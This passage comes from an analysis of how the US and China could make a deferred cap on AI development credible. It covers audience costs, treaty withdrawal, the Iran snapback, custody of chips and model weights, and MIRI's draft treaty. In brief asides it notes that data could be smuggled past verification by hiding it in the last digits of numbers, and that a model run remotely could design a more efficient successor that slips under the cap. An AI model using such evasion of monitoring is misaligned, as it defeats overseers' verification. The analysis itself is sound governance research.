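The succession problem matters most when the trigger is the automation of AI research. Patell and Guest consider a system that would help build a successor only if that successor had the same safeguard. They warn that this could be dangerous because developers may need to change an AI system's goals to prevent accidents, and someone could use the same technique to make bad goals permanent.

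Foreclosure replaces the rival's doubts about the sender's intentions with doubts about the lock. Suppose a lock works perfectly on every data centre the rival knows about, but the rival believes there is a 15 per cent chance that the sender has a hidden one and would use it to break the cap. The rival's expected loss from signing is 15, more than the 10 it loses if the agreement collapses, so it should still refuse to sign.

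### How much depends on the assumptions

Real governments vary more than a two-type model allows. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the sender would gain nothing from breaking the cap, a 30 per cent chance that it would gain 60 and a 20 per cent chance that it would gain 150. A penalty of 60 deters the type that would gain 60 but still leaves an expected loss of 20, so the rival refuses. With more types, a penalty too small for the worst case may still reduce the danger a great deal, which leaves less risk for other safeguards to cover.

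The finding that sunk costs are useless also depends on the assumption that restrained and aggressive senders value a working agreement equally. In Patell and Guest's basic game, the agreement lets each of them avoid a loss of 10. But a government that fears losing control of its own AI may value a mutual cap for its own sake.

Martin's model allows for this difference. In it, a state wants to join an international institution, and everyone gets zero if the others refuse to cooperate. Suppose cooperation is worth 30 to a reliable state and 10 to an unreliable one. Breaking the rules is worth 60, but the institution imposes a punishment of 40, which leaves a gain of 20. The reliable state will comply because 30 is more than 20, while the unreliable state will join and cheat.

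With an entry fee of 25, which is a sunk cost, the reliable state still gains 5 by joining, but the unreliable one would lose 5 even if it cheated, so it stays out. Any fee between 20 and 30 separates them, because a lower fee lets the unreliable state in and a higher one keeps both out.

Neither safeguard would have been enough alone. The punishment of 40 does not stop the unreliable state from cheating, and without punishment even the reliable state would cheat, because 60 is more than 30. For an AI agreement, this suggests that an expensive entry requirement could make up for a somewhat weak penalty, provided restrained governments value the agreement more.

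Kydd (2000) gives a related condition in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*. In his theory, trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate.

Some evidence suggests that entry requirements can sort states in practice. Martin cites Jana von Stein's work on Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty, which commits signatories to avoid certain currency practices. Von Stein found that the article screened out states that would have struggled to comply and did little to constrain those that signed. The sorting may be much easier there than with AI, though, because breaking a currency rule does not offer anyone dominance.

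The basic game also assumes that a given signal costs both types the same. Some measures, such as early inspections that could expose a secret project, might cost an aggressive state more. These could separate the types even if both valued the agreement equally.

The rival's threshold also changes when its alternative is refusing to sign instead of preventive war. The rival compares what it would lose by choosing the alternative with what it would lose if betrayed. Suppose it would lose 100 if betrayed. If it would lose 50 in a preventive war, it should accept up to a 50 per cent chance of betrayal, but if it would lose only 2 by refusing to sign, it should accept at most a 2 per cent chance. A promise credible enough to prevent a war may therefore be far too weak to persuade the rival to sign.

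But refusing to sign does not stop the sender from building dominant AI, whereas a successful attack might. If the rival thinks it has a 30 per cent chance of losing 100 in an unrestricted race, refusing carries an expected loss of 30, so the rival can accept the promise with much more doubt about the sender. A country that expects to lose the race therefore has more reason to accept an imperfect promise than one that expects to win.

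The model's most questionable assumption is that the sender will certainly achieve dominance. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains that the political scientists Debs and Monteiro treat a military build-up as a choice that others may be able to deter. New weapons can take years to deploy, so stronger states that clearly see the investment can threaten to strike before the weapons are ready. If the threat works, the build-up never starts and nobody needs a promise of restraint. This is less reassuring for AI, because laboratories can hide their progress more easily and a strike on a nuclear-armed state would be extremely dangerous.

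Patell and Guest themselves doubt that dominance is certain, or even possible. They regard dominance as the hardest case for reassurance, in which a credible promise might need technical breakthroughs and a great deal of policy work. In their view, a real rival would be unsure whether AI can bring dominance, whether the United States is on course to get it, and whether the United States would abuse it. The rival might also expect to catch up eventually, in which case restraint would need to last only until then. They argue that modest measures could then reassure the rival enough to prevent a war.

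Suppose the rival thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that dominance is possible and, if it is, a 50 per cent chance that the sender will reach it. The rival can then tolerate a 40 per cent chance that the sender is aggressive, compared with 10 per cent when dominance is certain.

Uncertainty about dominance may not last until the trigger, however. By the time AI does half of the research, the rival will know much more about what AI can do and who is ahead. If it then thinks the sender has an 80 per cent chance of achieving dominance, it can tolerate only a 12.5 per cent chance that the sender is aggressive. A rival that had good reason to sign in 2027 might therefore want to leave the agreement when the trigger arrives, even if it trusts the sender as much as before.

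## Public pledges, domestic law and automatic sanctions

To penalize broken promises, governments usually rely on voters who dislike them, laws that take time to undo, or sanctions that return automatically when a state cheats. None of these needs new technology, so an AI agreement could use all three from the day of signing.

### Would voters punish a broken promise?

*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) provided the first direct evidence of audience costs. Tomz ran experiments within opinion surveys, in which people read about an international crisis. In some versions the leader threatened force and then backed down, while in others he made no threat and stayed out. Neither leader used force, so any difference in approval came from the empty threat. Across a wide range of conditions, people judged the leader more harshly when he had made an empty threat.

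In *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, Trager and Vavreck (2011) point out that Tomz did not compare this penalty with the one for going to war. They ran two large survey experiments that measured a president's approval after every outcome of a crisis, including war. The penalty for backing down could be very large, but it depended on the cues that voters took from their parties. The size of the penalty also matters for an AI pledge, since voters' anger has to outweigh V.

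Those experiments concern threats, and the evidence on promises of restraint is more mixed. *Backing Out or Backing In?* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015) tested how Americans judge a president who promises to stay out of a foreign conflict and then enters it. They disapproved of him more for having broken his word. But *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (Takei and Paolino, 2022) repeated the experiment in the summer of 2021 and found that a president lost support for abandoning a threat but not for breaking a promise to stay out. If the penalty can disappear within a few years, a rival can hardly rely on it to enforce a commitment whose trigger date is unknown.

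Voters might also welcome their own government's breach of an AI cap. Patell and Guest doubt that Americans would want to punish their leaders for breaking a promise to an adversary if the United States seemed to benefit.

History supports that doubt. In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) reviewed crises since 1945, including Suez and the Cuban Missile Crisis, and found hardly any in which audience costs mattered significantly. The public cared more about the substance of a policy than about whether the leader had kept his word. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that opposed the use of force punished a leader for not carrying out a threat. By the same reasoning, a public that wants to win the AI race would probably forgive a president who broke the cap.

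Leaders also avoid committing themselves clearly, which leaves them room for excuses. Snyder and Borghard list several, such as claiming that the threat did not cover what the opponent did. A government that exceeded an AI cap could similarly call its training run a safety test or say that the other side had cheated first, and few voters could check either claim.

Their historical evidence would miss the most damaging failures, though, if leaders prevent them by avoiding threats they may have to abandon. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, give this as a reason to prefer experiments.

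A better case for audience costs comes from climate policy, where keeping a promise also means giving something up. Casler, Clark and Zucker argue in *Do Pledges Bind?* (2024) that voters' dislike of backing down from treaty commitments discourages governments from abandoning emissions targets. A target gives voters a simple benchmark for judging politicians. A numerical cap on training runs could do the same, but only if inspectors published figures that voters trusted.

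Voters might also want the cap for their own safety. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers public support for limits on AI plausible in the United States and Britain. A president who broke the cap could then lose votes, mostly because voters disliked the new policy rather than the president's inconsistency. That penalty would disappear if voters no longer thought AI was dangerous.

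### Whether rivals notice, and what they remember

Audience costs reassure a rival only if the rival believes in them. Takei and colleagues tested this belief in October 2025 with 1,404 American adults, who read about a dispute between the United States and an unnamed country over an American military base. The country's leader either threatened to remove the base by force or made no threat, and in both cases took no action. Participants estimated whether the leader's own people would approve of his handling of the dispute. The empty threat lowered the share who expected approval by 28.6 percentage points.

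The drop was 27.1 points when the country was a democracy and 30.0 when it was a dictatorship, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This suggests that Americans would think a Chinese leader could tie his hands about as well as an elected one could. But the participants were members of the public judging a threat, and intelligence analysts judging a promise might be harder to convince.

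A broken promise can also damage a state's reputation abroad. Takei (2025), in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, surveyed 1,515 American adults in May 2024. They read that either China or Japan had announced a massive military build-up in the 2030s. Half also read that this departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace or military restraint. All respondents then rated, from 1 to 4, how likely they would be to believe the country's future commitments.

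| Country | Change in average rating after learning of the broken commitment | Change in share likely to believe future commitments |
|---|---|---|
| China | −0.40 | −18 percentage points |
| Japan | −0.16 | −5 percentage points (not statistically significant) |

The design isolates the effect of the broken promise well, because both groups read about the same build-up. The results were weaker when Takei asked about support for the new policy, willingness to work with the government, and trust in the government and its citizens. Only three of the eight comparisons were statistically significant, and people were no less willing to work with either country.

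This experiment shows that foreigners trust a state less after it breaks a promise. Patell and Guest cite it as evidence for a broader claim, that audience costs can make assurances credible. Takei leaves open whether the prospect of losing foreigners' trust makes the original promise more credible.

The gap between China and Japan also matters for American promises. If allied publics forgive the United States for breaking a promise as readily as Americans forgave Japan, most of the damage will be to its reputation in China. That would hurt the United States only if it still needed China to believe its promises.

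### What a statute or treaty adds

A law can slow down a government that wants to break its word. If Congress writes the cap into a statute, a president can lawfully remove it only if both houses vote for repeal. China would learn from the debate that the promise was in danger. In China, where the Communist Party controls the legislature, a statute would delay the leadership much less.

Ratifying a treaty is harder than leaving one. In the United States, ratification needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, but presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking the Senate. Congress tried to slow withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed surveillance flights, by requiring 120 days' warning before the government gave notice that it was leaving. In May 2020 the Trump administration gave notice without waiting, because it considered the requirement unconstitutional.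 The United States left that November.

Even so, ratification can change how others behave. Martin cites Yoram Haftel's research on bilateral investment treaties, in which governments promise to protect foreign investors. Investment increased after both governments ratified a treaty, but not when they only signed it. This suggests that investors responded more to the commitment than to the act of signing. However, many of these treaties let an investor take a government to arbitration. An AI treaty would need its own way to penalize a breach.

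Martin describes most international institutions as "weak commitment" devices, because their penalties deter only reliable states from cheating. When joining requires no sacrifice, unreliable states join too, so others must rely on their existing beliefs about who is reliable. Suppose China would gain 20 from cooperating with a reliable United States and lose 80 if an unreliable one cheated. China should cooperate only if it is more than 80 per cent sure that the United States is reliable, and an American signature would not make China more certain.

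An entry fee like the one in Martin's example would give China more information, but the right amount is hard to set. The World Trade Organization has no fixed terms of admission, so its members negotiate them with each applicant. In Martin's model, this flexibility is better than fixed terms because the right fee depends on what each applicant would gain by cooperating or cheating. With a deferred AI commitment, negotiators would have to estimate both gains years before the trigger.

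Stronger penalties are not always better. Martin draws on work by George Downs and David Rocke, who argue that states deliberately leave some weakness in their institutions. If cooperation becomes unexpectedly burdensome, a severe penalty for each lapse may lead a state to abandon the agreement altogether. Governments therefore often give themselves a lawful way out.

### Leaving without breaking the treaty

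A withdrawal clause lets a state end its obligations by giving notice, and notice periods vary widely. Many arms control treaties also require the state to claim that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests, but the state itself decides whether they have.

| Treaty | Notice required | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Two years | Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty ended in 1936 |
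| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Three months | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, but many members do not recognise it |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Six months | The United States left in 2002 |
| Paris Agreement on climate change (2015) | One year | The United States has given notice twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | One year, and a state at war must wait until the conflict ends | No state has withdrawn |

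Finke applies this experience to a cap on the computing power that developers may use to train an AI model. The scenario assumes that China and the members of NATO sign, that nobody can switch off another signatory's chips, and that the main reason to comply is reputation. Finke recommends the following terms:

- The agreement lasts five years. During that time a new organisation proposes the conditions for relaxing the cap, which must address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption.
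- If the parties cannot agree on those conditions after five years, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it.
- A state may withdraw because of extraordinary events if it gives four months' notice.

The four-month figure is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to match the leading signatories and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about four months, so signatories would have time to respond before the new one opened. Four months is short compared with other treaties, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau studied. If no outsider could realistically develop frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

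Finke's cap starts immediately and loosens later, whereas a deferred cap starts at the trigger. A five-year term that began at signing could run out before the deferred cap applied, so the term should start at the trigger. But governments could use the withdrawal clause from signing. A government that saw the trigger coming could give notice and leave four months later without a penalty for breach.

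Notice still has some value, because it tells the rival what is coming. In the earlier example, the rival needs two months to detect a breach and four to respond. Notice of withdrawal removes the need for detection, so a four-month notice period gives the rival just enough time to respond. This works only if the departing state keeps to the cap until the notice period ends. Negotiators could also require longer notice as the trigger approaches, or suspend the right to withdraw for a fixed period after the trigger.

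### The Iranian snapback

Voters and legislators have to choose to punish a breach, but negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran tried to make punishment the default. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the UN Security Council passed Resolution 2231, which lifted sanctions and included a procedure, known as snapback, for restoring them.

1. A participant in the deal tells the Security Council that another participant has committed "significant non-performance".
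2. The Council has 30 days to adopt a resolution that keeps the sanctions lifted.
3. Any permanent member can veto that resolution.
4. If the Council does not adopt one, the old sanctions return.

A veto normally blocks sanctions, but here it would bring them back. Russia and China could not protect Iran by voting no, and a single Western power with a veto could restore the sanctions even if everyone else objected.

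In May 2018, President Trump made the first major departure from the deal by withdrawing and beginning to restore American sanctions, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits. Snapback gave Iran no comparable way to punish the United States. From 2019, Iran exceeded the limits in stages.

In August 2020 the United States tried to use snapback. Thirteen of the Security Council's fifteen members objected, most arguing that it was no longer a participant in the Iran nuclear deal. The United States declared the following month that the sanctions had returned, but nearly every other government ignored the declaration, and the Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

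Britain, France and Germany, which were still participants, started the procedure on 28 August 2025. They offered to delay the sanctions if Iran restored inspectors' access, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On 19 September, a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won four of the nine votes it needed. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also won four votes a week later. The sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September, New York time.

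The snapback procedure worked as its designers intended, but the results were mixed. The European Union restored its own sanctions within two days. Russia and China called the snapback invalid and refused to recognise it. In November, Iran ended an arrangement with international inspectors that it had accepted in September. The outcome is hard to attribute to snapback alone, because Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June.

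Snapback removed the need to win a vote, but somebody still had to decide to use it. The Europeans waited more than six years after Iran first exceeded the limits, and acted seven weeks before the power was due to expire. A similar delay would make an AI agreement useless if breakout took only months. The agreement's snapback power would also have to remain in force after the trigger, however late that came.

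The Iranian design would need other changes before it could bind the United States or China. Few countries could afford to stop trading with either one, even if a UN resolution required it. Instead, each government could suspend some of its own restrictions on the other at signing, such as export controls on chips or rare earths. The restrictions would return on a fixed date unless each government confirmed that the other was complying. Neither would need other countries to enforce the penalty, but a false accusation would trigger it as easily as a real breach.

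### Promises by AI companies

AI companies have already made and changed promises of restraint. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, contained something like a deferred commitment, a promise to pause development if the company's models became too dangerous for its existing safeguards. Under a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

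The exception covers a close race, when a pause would hurt Anthropic most. The company wrote the promise and could change it without anyone else's consent. This suggests that even sincere promises of this kind can be weakened. A government that kept the sole right to amend its cap might well add a similar exception.

The comparison with states is limited. Anthropic's competitors had not agreed to pause in return, whereas the United States and China would each hold back in exchange for the other doing the same. Companies, unlike states, are also subject to governments that can force them to comply. And the episode provides no evidence of how voters would treat a president who broke a treaty.

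The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has a similar weakness. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it, as NDTV Profit noted in *"Robust Internal Control"* (2026). Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to "self-police" AI development* (2026).

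Martin's model predicts that an institution will attract many members if joining requires no sacrifice, and that those members will often break its rules. The six signatures are therefore weak evidence of which companies would comply when doing so went against their interests. The external audits could become more informative if the auditors published their findings.

It matters more to Beijing whether Washington could make these companies obey a cap. The accord gives the US government no new power to stop a training run. A statute granting that power would at least show that a president who wanted to keep the promise had the legal means.

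## Placing chips or model weights with a third party

A government that places chips or model weights with a third party gives that party physical or cryptographic control of them, and loses them if it cheats. Without such custody, it can amend its own laws, leave a treaty or ignore a voluntary accord and still have everything it needs to break its promise.

Chips or model weights held by a third party can serve as a deposit, a form of reducible cost. If the government would also need them to cheat, giving them up makes cheating slower as well as more expensive. Unlike money, which serves only as a deposit, chips can also slow cheating, depending on how many the government keeps at home.

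Suppose a government owns five million AI chips and needs one million of them for three months to complete a forbidden training run. If it places two million abroad, it can still start the run at home immediately, and it loses only the chips it deposited. If it places 4.5 million abroad, the half million left at home would need about six months, which gives its rival three more months to respond.

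### The terms of custody

A government has to hand over the chips or model weights before the trigger is reached. A promise to hand them over once AI does half of the research is itself a deferred promise, and a government that has decided to break the cap would break that promise too.

A custodian that is the owner's rival would act quickly after a breach, but it could also confiscate the assets on a false accusation. An ally of the owner might never act at all. The United States and China would need a custodian that both trust and neither can easily coerce, and few countries qualify.

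| | Money in escrow | Chips in another country | Model weights under split keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the owner hands over** | Funds or other valuables | Possession of working chips | The power to decrypt a model alone |
| **Who holds it** | A bank or a neutral government | The host country | Several key holders, perhaps including the rival |
| **Use the owner keeps** | None, except perhaps interest | Remote use | Use on approved machines while enough holders agree |
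| **What happens after a breach** | The custodian keeps the money | The host cuts the power, or seizes or destroys the chips | The holders withhold or delete their keys |
| **Main weakness** | The sum may be too small | The owner may have enough chips at home | The owner may have another copy |

The agreement must also define a breach in terms the custodian can apply. An oversized training run is an obvious breach, but refusing inspectors, letting the deposit shrink and trying to recover it early should also count. Otherwise, a government could prepare its breakout in stages without losing anything.

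Negotiators would argue about the burden of proof. The owner would want its assets back unless someone proves a breach, while its rival would want the custodian to keep them unless inspectors confirm compliance. For a training cap, the rival has the better case because the owner holds most of the evidence. But a compliant government could then lose its assets if inspectors tried in good faith to confirm its compliance and failed. A reasonable compromise would be to suspend the owner's access while doubts last, and destroy the assets only after a finding of breach or an attempt to take them by force.

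Patell and Guest also consider removing people from the decision, which they call automatic degradation. Their toy example is a switch that cuts the power to important military data centres when it detects an American first strike. Nobody could delay such a penalty, but a rival could set it off by faking the signal, so the owner would need to be very sure of the sensors. That is harder with a training cap, because a forbidden run may look from outside like ordinary use of a data centre.

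### Chips in another country

Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it cannot easily coerce. American companies would still use the chips remotely to train or run models, but the host country could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise.

This arrangement is meant to back a promise not to threaten other countries' survival. A training cap is different because the owner could break it using the deposited chips themselves. The host would therefore need to know how the owner was using the chips, and guarding the building would not be enough.

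One way to find out comes from Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, who give neutral territory a different role. In their design, a state keeps its chips at home and proves what it did with them elsewhere:

1. Equipment in the state's own data centre produces cryptographic commitments, short codes that fix what the data were without revealing them.
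2. The state later sends the data, encrypted, to a data centre on neutral ground.
3. Software there checks the data against the codes and runs the other side's tests for violations.
4. Both sides see the results, and the neutral centre deletes the data.

Harack and colleagues know of no system that fully achieves this, but think existing hardware could come close. They also suggest using several neutral centres in different jurisdictions, so that a disputed result can be checked elsewhere.

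This arrangement lets the other side check the state's work but doesn't give it control of the state's chips, so a state caught cheating would still have all of them. A host that held the chips and also ran these checks could detect a forbidden run and stop it, but the owner would have to trust the host with equipment that handles its companies' secrets.

### Why weights are harder to hold

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. A chip can be in only one place at a time, but anyone who can read a file of weights can copy it, so handing over one copy doesn't show that no others remain.

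Encryption is a partial solution. Harack and colleagues describe special hardware at the boundary of a data centre that encrypts everything leaving it, using one key from each of two governments. Neither government can then read the output alone, and a stolen copy is useless without both keys. In one variant, neutral parties hold additional keys. The design is meant for verification, but it could also protect model weights held by a third party.

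Splitting a single key allows more flexible rules. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method in 1979 that lets a chosen number of holders, say any two out of three, rebuild a key together. It hides the key as the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis. If the key is 7 and the line rises by 3 at each step, the holders receive the heights at steps one, two and three, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two holders can draw the line and read off 7. One holder alone cannot, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. (Real systems use very large numbers and a slightly different arithmetic, so that a single share gives nothing away.)

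If Washington, Beijing and Switzerland each held one share of the key to an American model, and any two shares could open it, Beijing and Switzerland could do so without Washington. No American laboratory would accept that. It would be safer to encrypt the model twice, once with a key that only Washington holds and once with a key that Beijing and Switzerland each hold. Washington would then need the consent of either Beijing or Switzerland to open the model, and they could not open it without Washington.

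However, a computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and whoever controls the computer at that moment may be able to copy them. The key holders would therefore also need to take custody of the chips, or at least inspect and guard them closely, while the weights are in use.

Proving that no other copy exists is harder still. It is practically impossible for a model that already exists at signing, because an engineer could have saved a copy months earlier. It is more feasible for a model that the state trains later, inside a data centre that both sides have already inspected and sealed off. Deferral helps because the models that will matter most at the trigger do not exist yet. But Harack and colleagues warn that data can leak even across a guarded boundary. A state might, for instance, hide data in the last digits of numbers that inspectors take for noise.

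Even if the deposited weights are the only copy, they bind their owner only until it can train a replacement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that took four months to train would take about 40 days to replace after one year and about two weeks after two, on the same chips. Automated research could shorten this further. A government that breaks a training cap also wants a better model than the one it deposited, so losing the old one may matter little to it.

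### MIRI's rules for chips at home

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to stop the development of AI far more capable than people. Their draft treaty has unusually detailed rules for concentrating and monitoring chips. It covers any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, processors made by the US company Nvidia. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

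- **Declaration:** Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each state moves all covered clusters into declared sites and registers the chips' location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers. It updates the register at least every 90 days.
- **Movement:** A state gives at least 14 days' notice before moving chips, and the treaty's technical body must approve the transfer.
- **Disposal:** Broken chips count as working ones until the technical body certifies their destruction.
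- **Use:** Inspectors and equipment monitor the chips continuously. If they cannot rule out forbidden activity, the state must switch the chips off.
- **Training:** The treaty bans new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval for those above 10²².

The cluster limit makes the training limits harder to evade. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a small undeclared cluster could not practically complete a banned run. Larger hidden stocks of chips are a greater worry. They think intelligence services could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s, but are unsure about one with 1,000.

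Large data centres stay where they are and remain privately owned. The owners of smaller clusters may have to move their chips into a bigger centre and use them remotely. Because nothing leaves the country, these rules amount to monitoring. The state could still expel the inspectors and keep the chips.

The draft's withdrawal terms are closer to custody. A state that withdraws must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, either surrender its covered chips and chipmaking equipment or permanently disable them. But a state that is leaving to build advanced AI has good reason to refuse. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem and mention moving key infrastructure to third countries beforehand as one remedy, though they leave it out of their draft.

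The draft's rules on breach could also let the United States or China block a finding against itself. The two countries are the initial members of an Executive Council that can order a violator to give up AI hardware. The council decides by consensus, and the draft makes no exception for a member accused of a breach. If one country blocked a finding, the other could respond only by acting alone, through "protective actions" that range from cyberattacks to military strikes.

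MIRI's treaty would take effect at once, so a deferred version would need changes. In the earlier example, automated research cut breakout time to four months. If states began moving their chips only at the trigger, the 120 days the treaty allows for the move would take up nearly all of that time.

Scher and colleagues also argue against waiting. Once AI systems can do much of the work of AI research, governments have to control how companies run existing models as well as how they train new ones, and running models is harder to monitor. The same problem arises with chips held abroad, because an owner allowed to run its best models remotely could have them design a more efficient successor without exceeding the cap.

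### What happened to nuclear deposits

A 1994 agreement between North Korea and the United States shows the difference between monitoring an asset and holding it. Under the agreement, North Korea froze its plutonium programme at Yongbyon. About 8,000 used fuel rods, containing enough plutonium for several bombs, stayed there in a storage pond. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, monitored them with seals and cameras.

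The agreement was collapsing by late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of running a secret uranium programme and stopped fuel oil deliveries. In December North Korea broke the seals, disabled the cameras and expelled the inspectors, who left on 31 December. It announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 January 2003 and said later that year that it had finished extracting plutonium from the rods. It tested its first nuclear device on 9 October 2006.

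Because of the seals, the world knew within hours that North Korea had changed course, almost four years before the test. But North Korea still held the rods, and other governments did not use the warning to stop the programme. If the rods had been in another country, North Korea would have needed to make new ones and run them through a reactor.

On 28 December 2015 Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia and received natural uranium in exchange. The nuclear deal then limited its stock of low-enriched material to 300 kilograms. John Kerry, the US secretary of state, said the shipment more than tripled the time Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb, which had been two to three months.

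Iran's uranium shipment was closer to a sale than to a deposit, since Iran had no right to get the uranium back and so could not lose it by cheating. Iran kept thousands of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, so it could replace what it had shipped. The shipment was useful because replacing the uranium would take time.

Iran stayed within the stock limit until July 2019, 14 months after the United States left the deal. It began enriching to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade, in April 2021. The IAEA estimated that by 13 June 2025, when Israel began bombing its nuclear sites, Iran had nearly 10 tonnes of enriched uranium, including 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent. By the agency's measure, the 60 per cent material is enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. In November 2025 the IAEA reported that it had been unable to verify the stock since the attacks.

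Chip factories are the AI counterpart of the centrifuges. A state that deposits most of its chips but can make more will slowly regain the ability to break out. MIRI's draft therefore lets the Executive Council limit annual chip production, and a custody agreement would need a similar provision.

### When to return the deposit

An owner that gets its deposit back on a fixed date can wait, collect it and then break its promise. Patell and Guest point out that a schedule tied to stages of AI development has the same flaw.

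Their best reply is to deposit something the owner can use without ever getting it back, which is the main attraction of chips. They also suggest returning the deposit well after AI reaches an agreed level, which would give rivals a period of relative safety to catch up or negotiate something more durable.

Chips pose a further problem because they lose value as they age. Scher and colleagues put the useful life of an AI chip at only a few years. If a deposit worth 60 at signing loses half its value every two years, it will be worth about 21 after three years. To maintain the deposit's value, the owner would need to keep adding new chips, and the agreement would have to treat a missed delivery as a breach, punished by forfeiting the chips already abroad.

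### How large a deposit

The deposit has to be worth at least V, the gain from breaking the promise, even if V has grown enormously by the time the trigger occurs. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the owner's economy grows. They also raise the possibility of depositing things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts, though a government seems unlikely to give up dominance to recover them.

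Recent history gives little reason to rely on money as a deposit. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. Russia had not offered the reserves as a deposit and probably did not expect to lose access to so much, but the loss did not make it withdraw from Ukraine.

Chips have two advantages over money as a deposit. They probably become more valuable as AI does more of the research, so the deposit's value at least partly keeps up with the temptation to break the cap. Sending chips abroad also reduces V, the gain from breaking the cap. Suppose a government would gain 180 by breaking the cap with all its chips at home, but only 80 with two-thirds of them abroad, because it would progress more slowly and its rival might catch up. A deposit worth 90 is then enough, even though it is only half the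 original V.

If each side deposited the same number of chips, China would make a larger sacrifice than the United States. Public estimates suggested that China would produce about 400,000 of Huawei's AI chips in 2025, according to Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf*. Even if those estimates were too low, a deposit of a million chips would have taken years of China's production and far less of the United States'. Setting the deposit as a share of each country's computing capacity would be fairer, but each side would need to know the other's capacity.

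### Taking the deposit back by force

A government strong enough to dominate its rivals may also be strong enough to raid the custodian. Patell and Guest reply that the custodian could destroy the assets as soon as it noticed the breach. The owner would then have to strike its rival and the custodian at the same time, which is harder than striking the rival alone.

That reply works better against an open attack than against a secret training run, which the custodian may notice only after the owner has recovered its chips. A small country acting as custodian might also hesitate to destroy American property worth billions of dollars while the US government was threatening it.

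Spreading the deposit among several host countries would make the owner less likely to escape the penalty altogether. If a single host has a 70 per cent chance of acting, the owner has a 30 per cent chance of losing nothing. If three such hosts each hold a third of the chips and decide independently, that chance falls to about 3 per cent, though the owner's expected loss is still 70 per cent of the deposit. In practice, the hosts would watch one another, and if one gave way, the others might follow.

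### What a host country gains

The Trump administration's May 2025 data centre deals in the Gulf show how much power a host can acquire. According to reports cited by Just Security, the United States would let the United Arab Emirates buy the equivalent of 500,000 Nvidia chips a year. A fifth would go to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American companies operating there. The planned campus in Abu Dhabi could eventually hold 2.5 million of what were then Nvidia's best chips. The world's largest AI cluster had 200,000 chips at the time.

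These were commercial deals, and nobody offered the chips as security for a promise. But Just Security expected bargaining power to shift as the deals went on. If the Gulf states became dissatisfied, or decided that AI was too important to leave to others, they could freeze payments, turn to Chinese suppliers or even try to take control of the chips. The United States could restrict further export licences.

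Refusing a licence stops the next delivery but leaves the host with the chips it already has. The host's position is therefore strongest just after a large shipment and weakens as the chips age and need replacing. If the commitment were triggered just after a shipment, the host might be able to sell its cooperation to the highest bidder or use the chips itself.

Some commentators have proposed "data embassies", which would place data in the Gulf centres under American jurisdiction. The arrangement would protect American companies from the host. But if it also stopped the host from inspecting the chips or switching them off, Beijing would have no reason to regard them as a deposit.

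## Infrastructure that makes rivals depend on each other

A rival has a stronger motive than a neutral custodian to punish a breach. Two states can use this by exchanging hostages, where each gives the other control over something it would itself need to break out.

Rulers once sealed treaties by sending their children to live at each other's courts. In 1960 Thomas Schelling described nuclear deterrence as a vast modern version of the practice, since each side's cities lay within reach of the other's missiles. *Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983) applied the idea to business, where such commitments mostly accompany irreversible, specialized investments. For example, a supplier might build a factory that can make parts for only one carmaker. If the carmaker pays for half of the factory, both companies lose money if the carmaker switches suppliers.

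A good hostage is something the giver values highly and the holder has little use for. Williamson joked that a king who loves two daughters equally should send the plainer one, because the captor will be less tempted to keep her. AI chips make poor hostages by this standard, since a rival would want them for itself. The holder must also be willing to harm the hostage if the giver breaks its commitment, even if this hurts the holder too.

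### What each side would hand over

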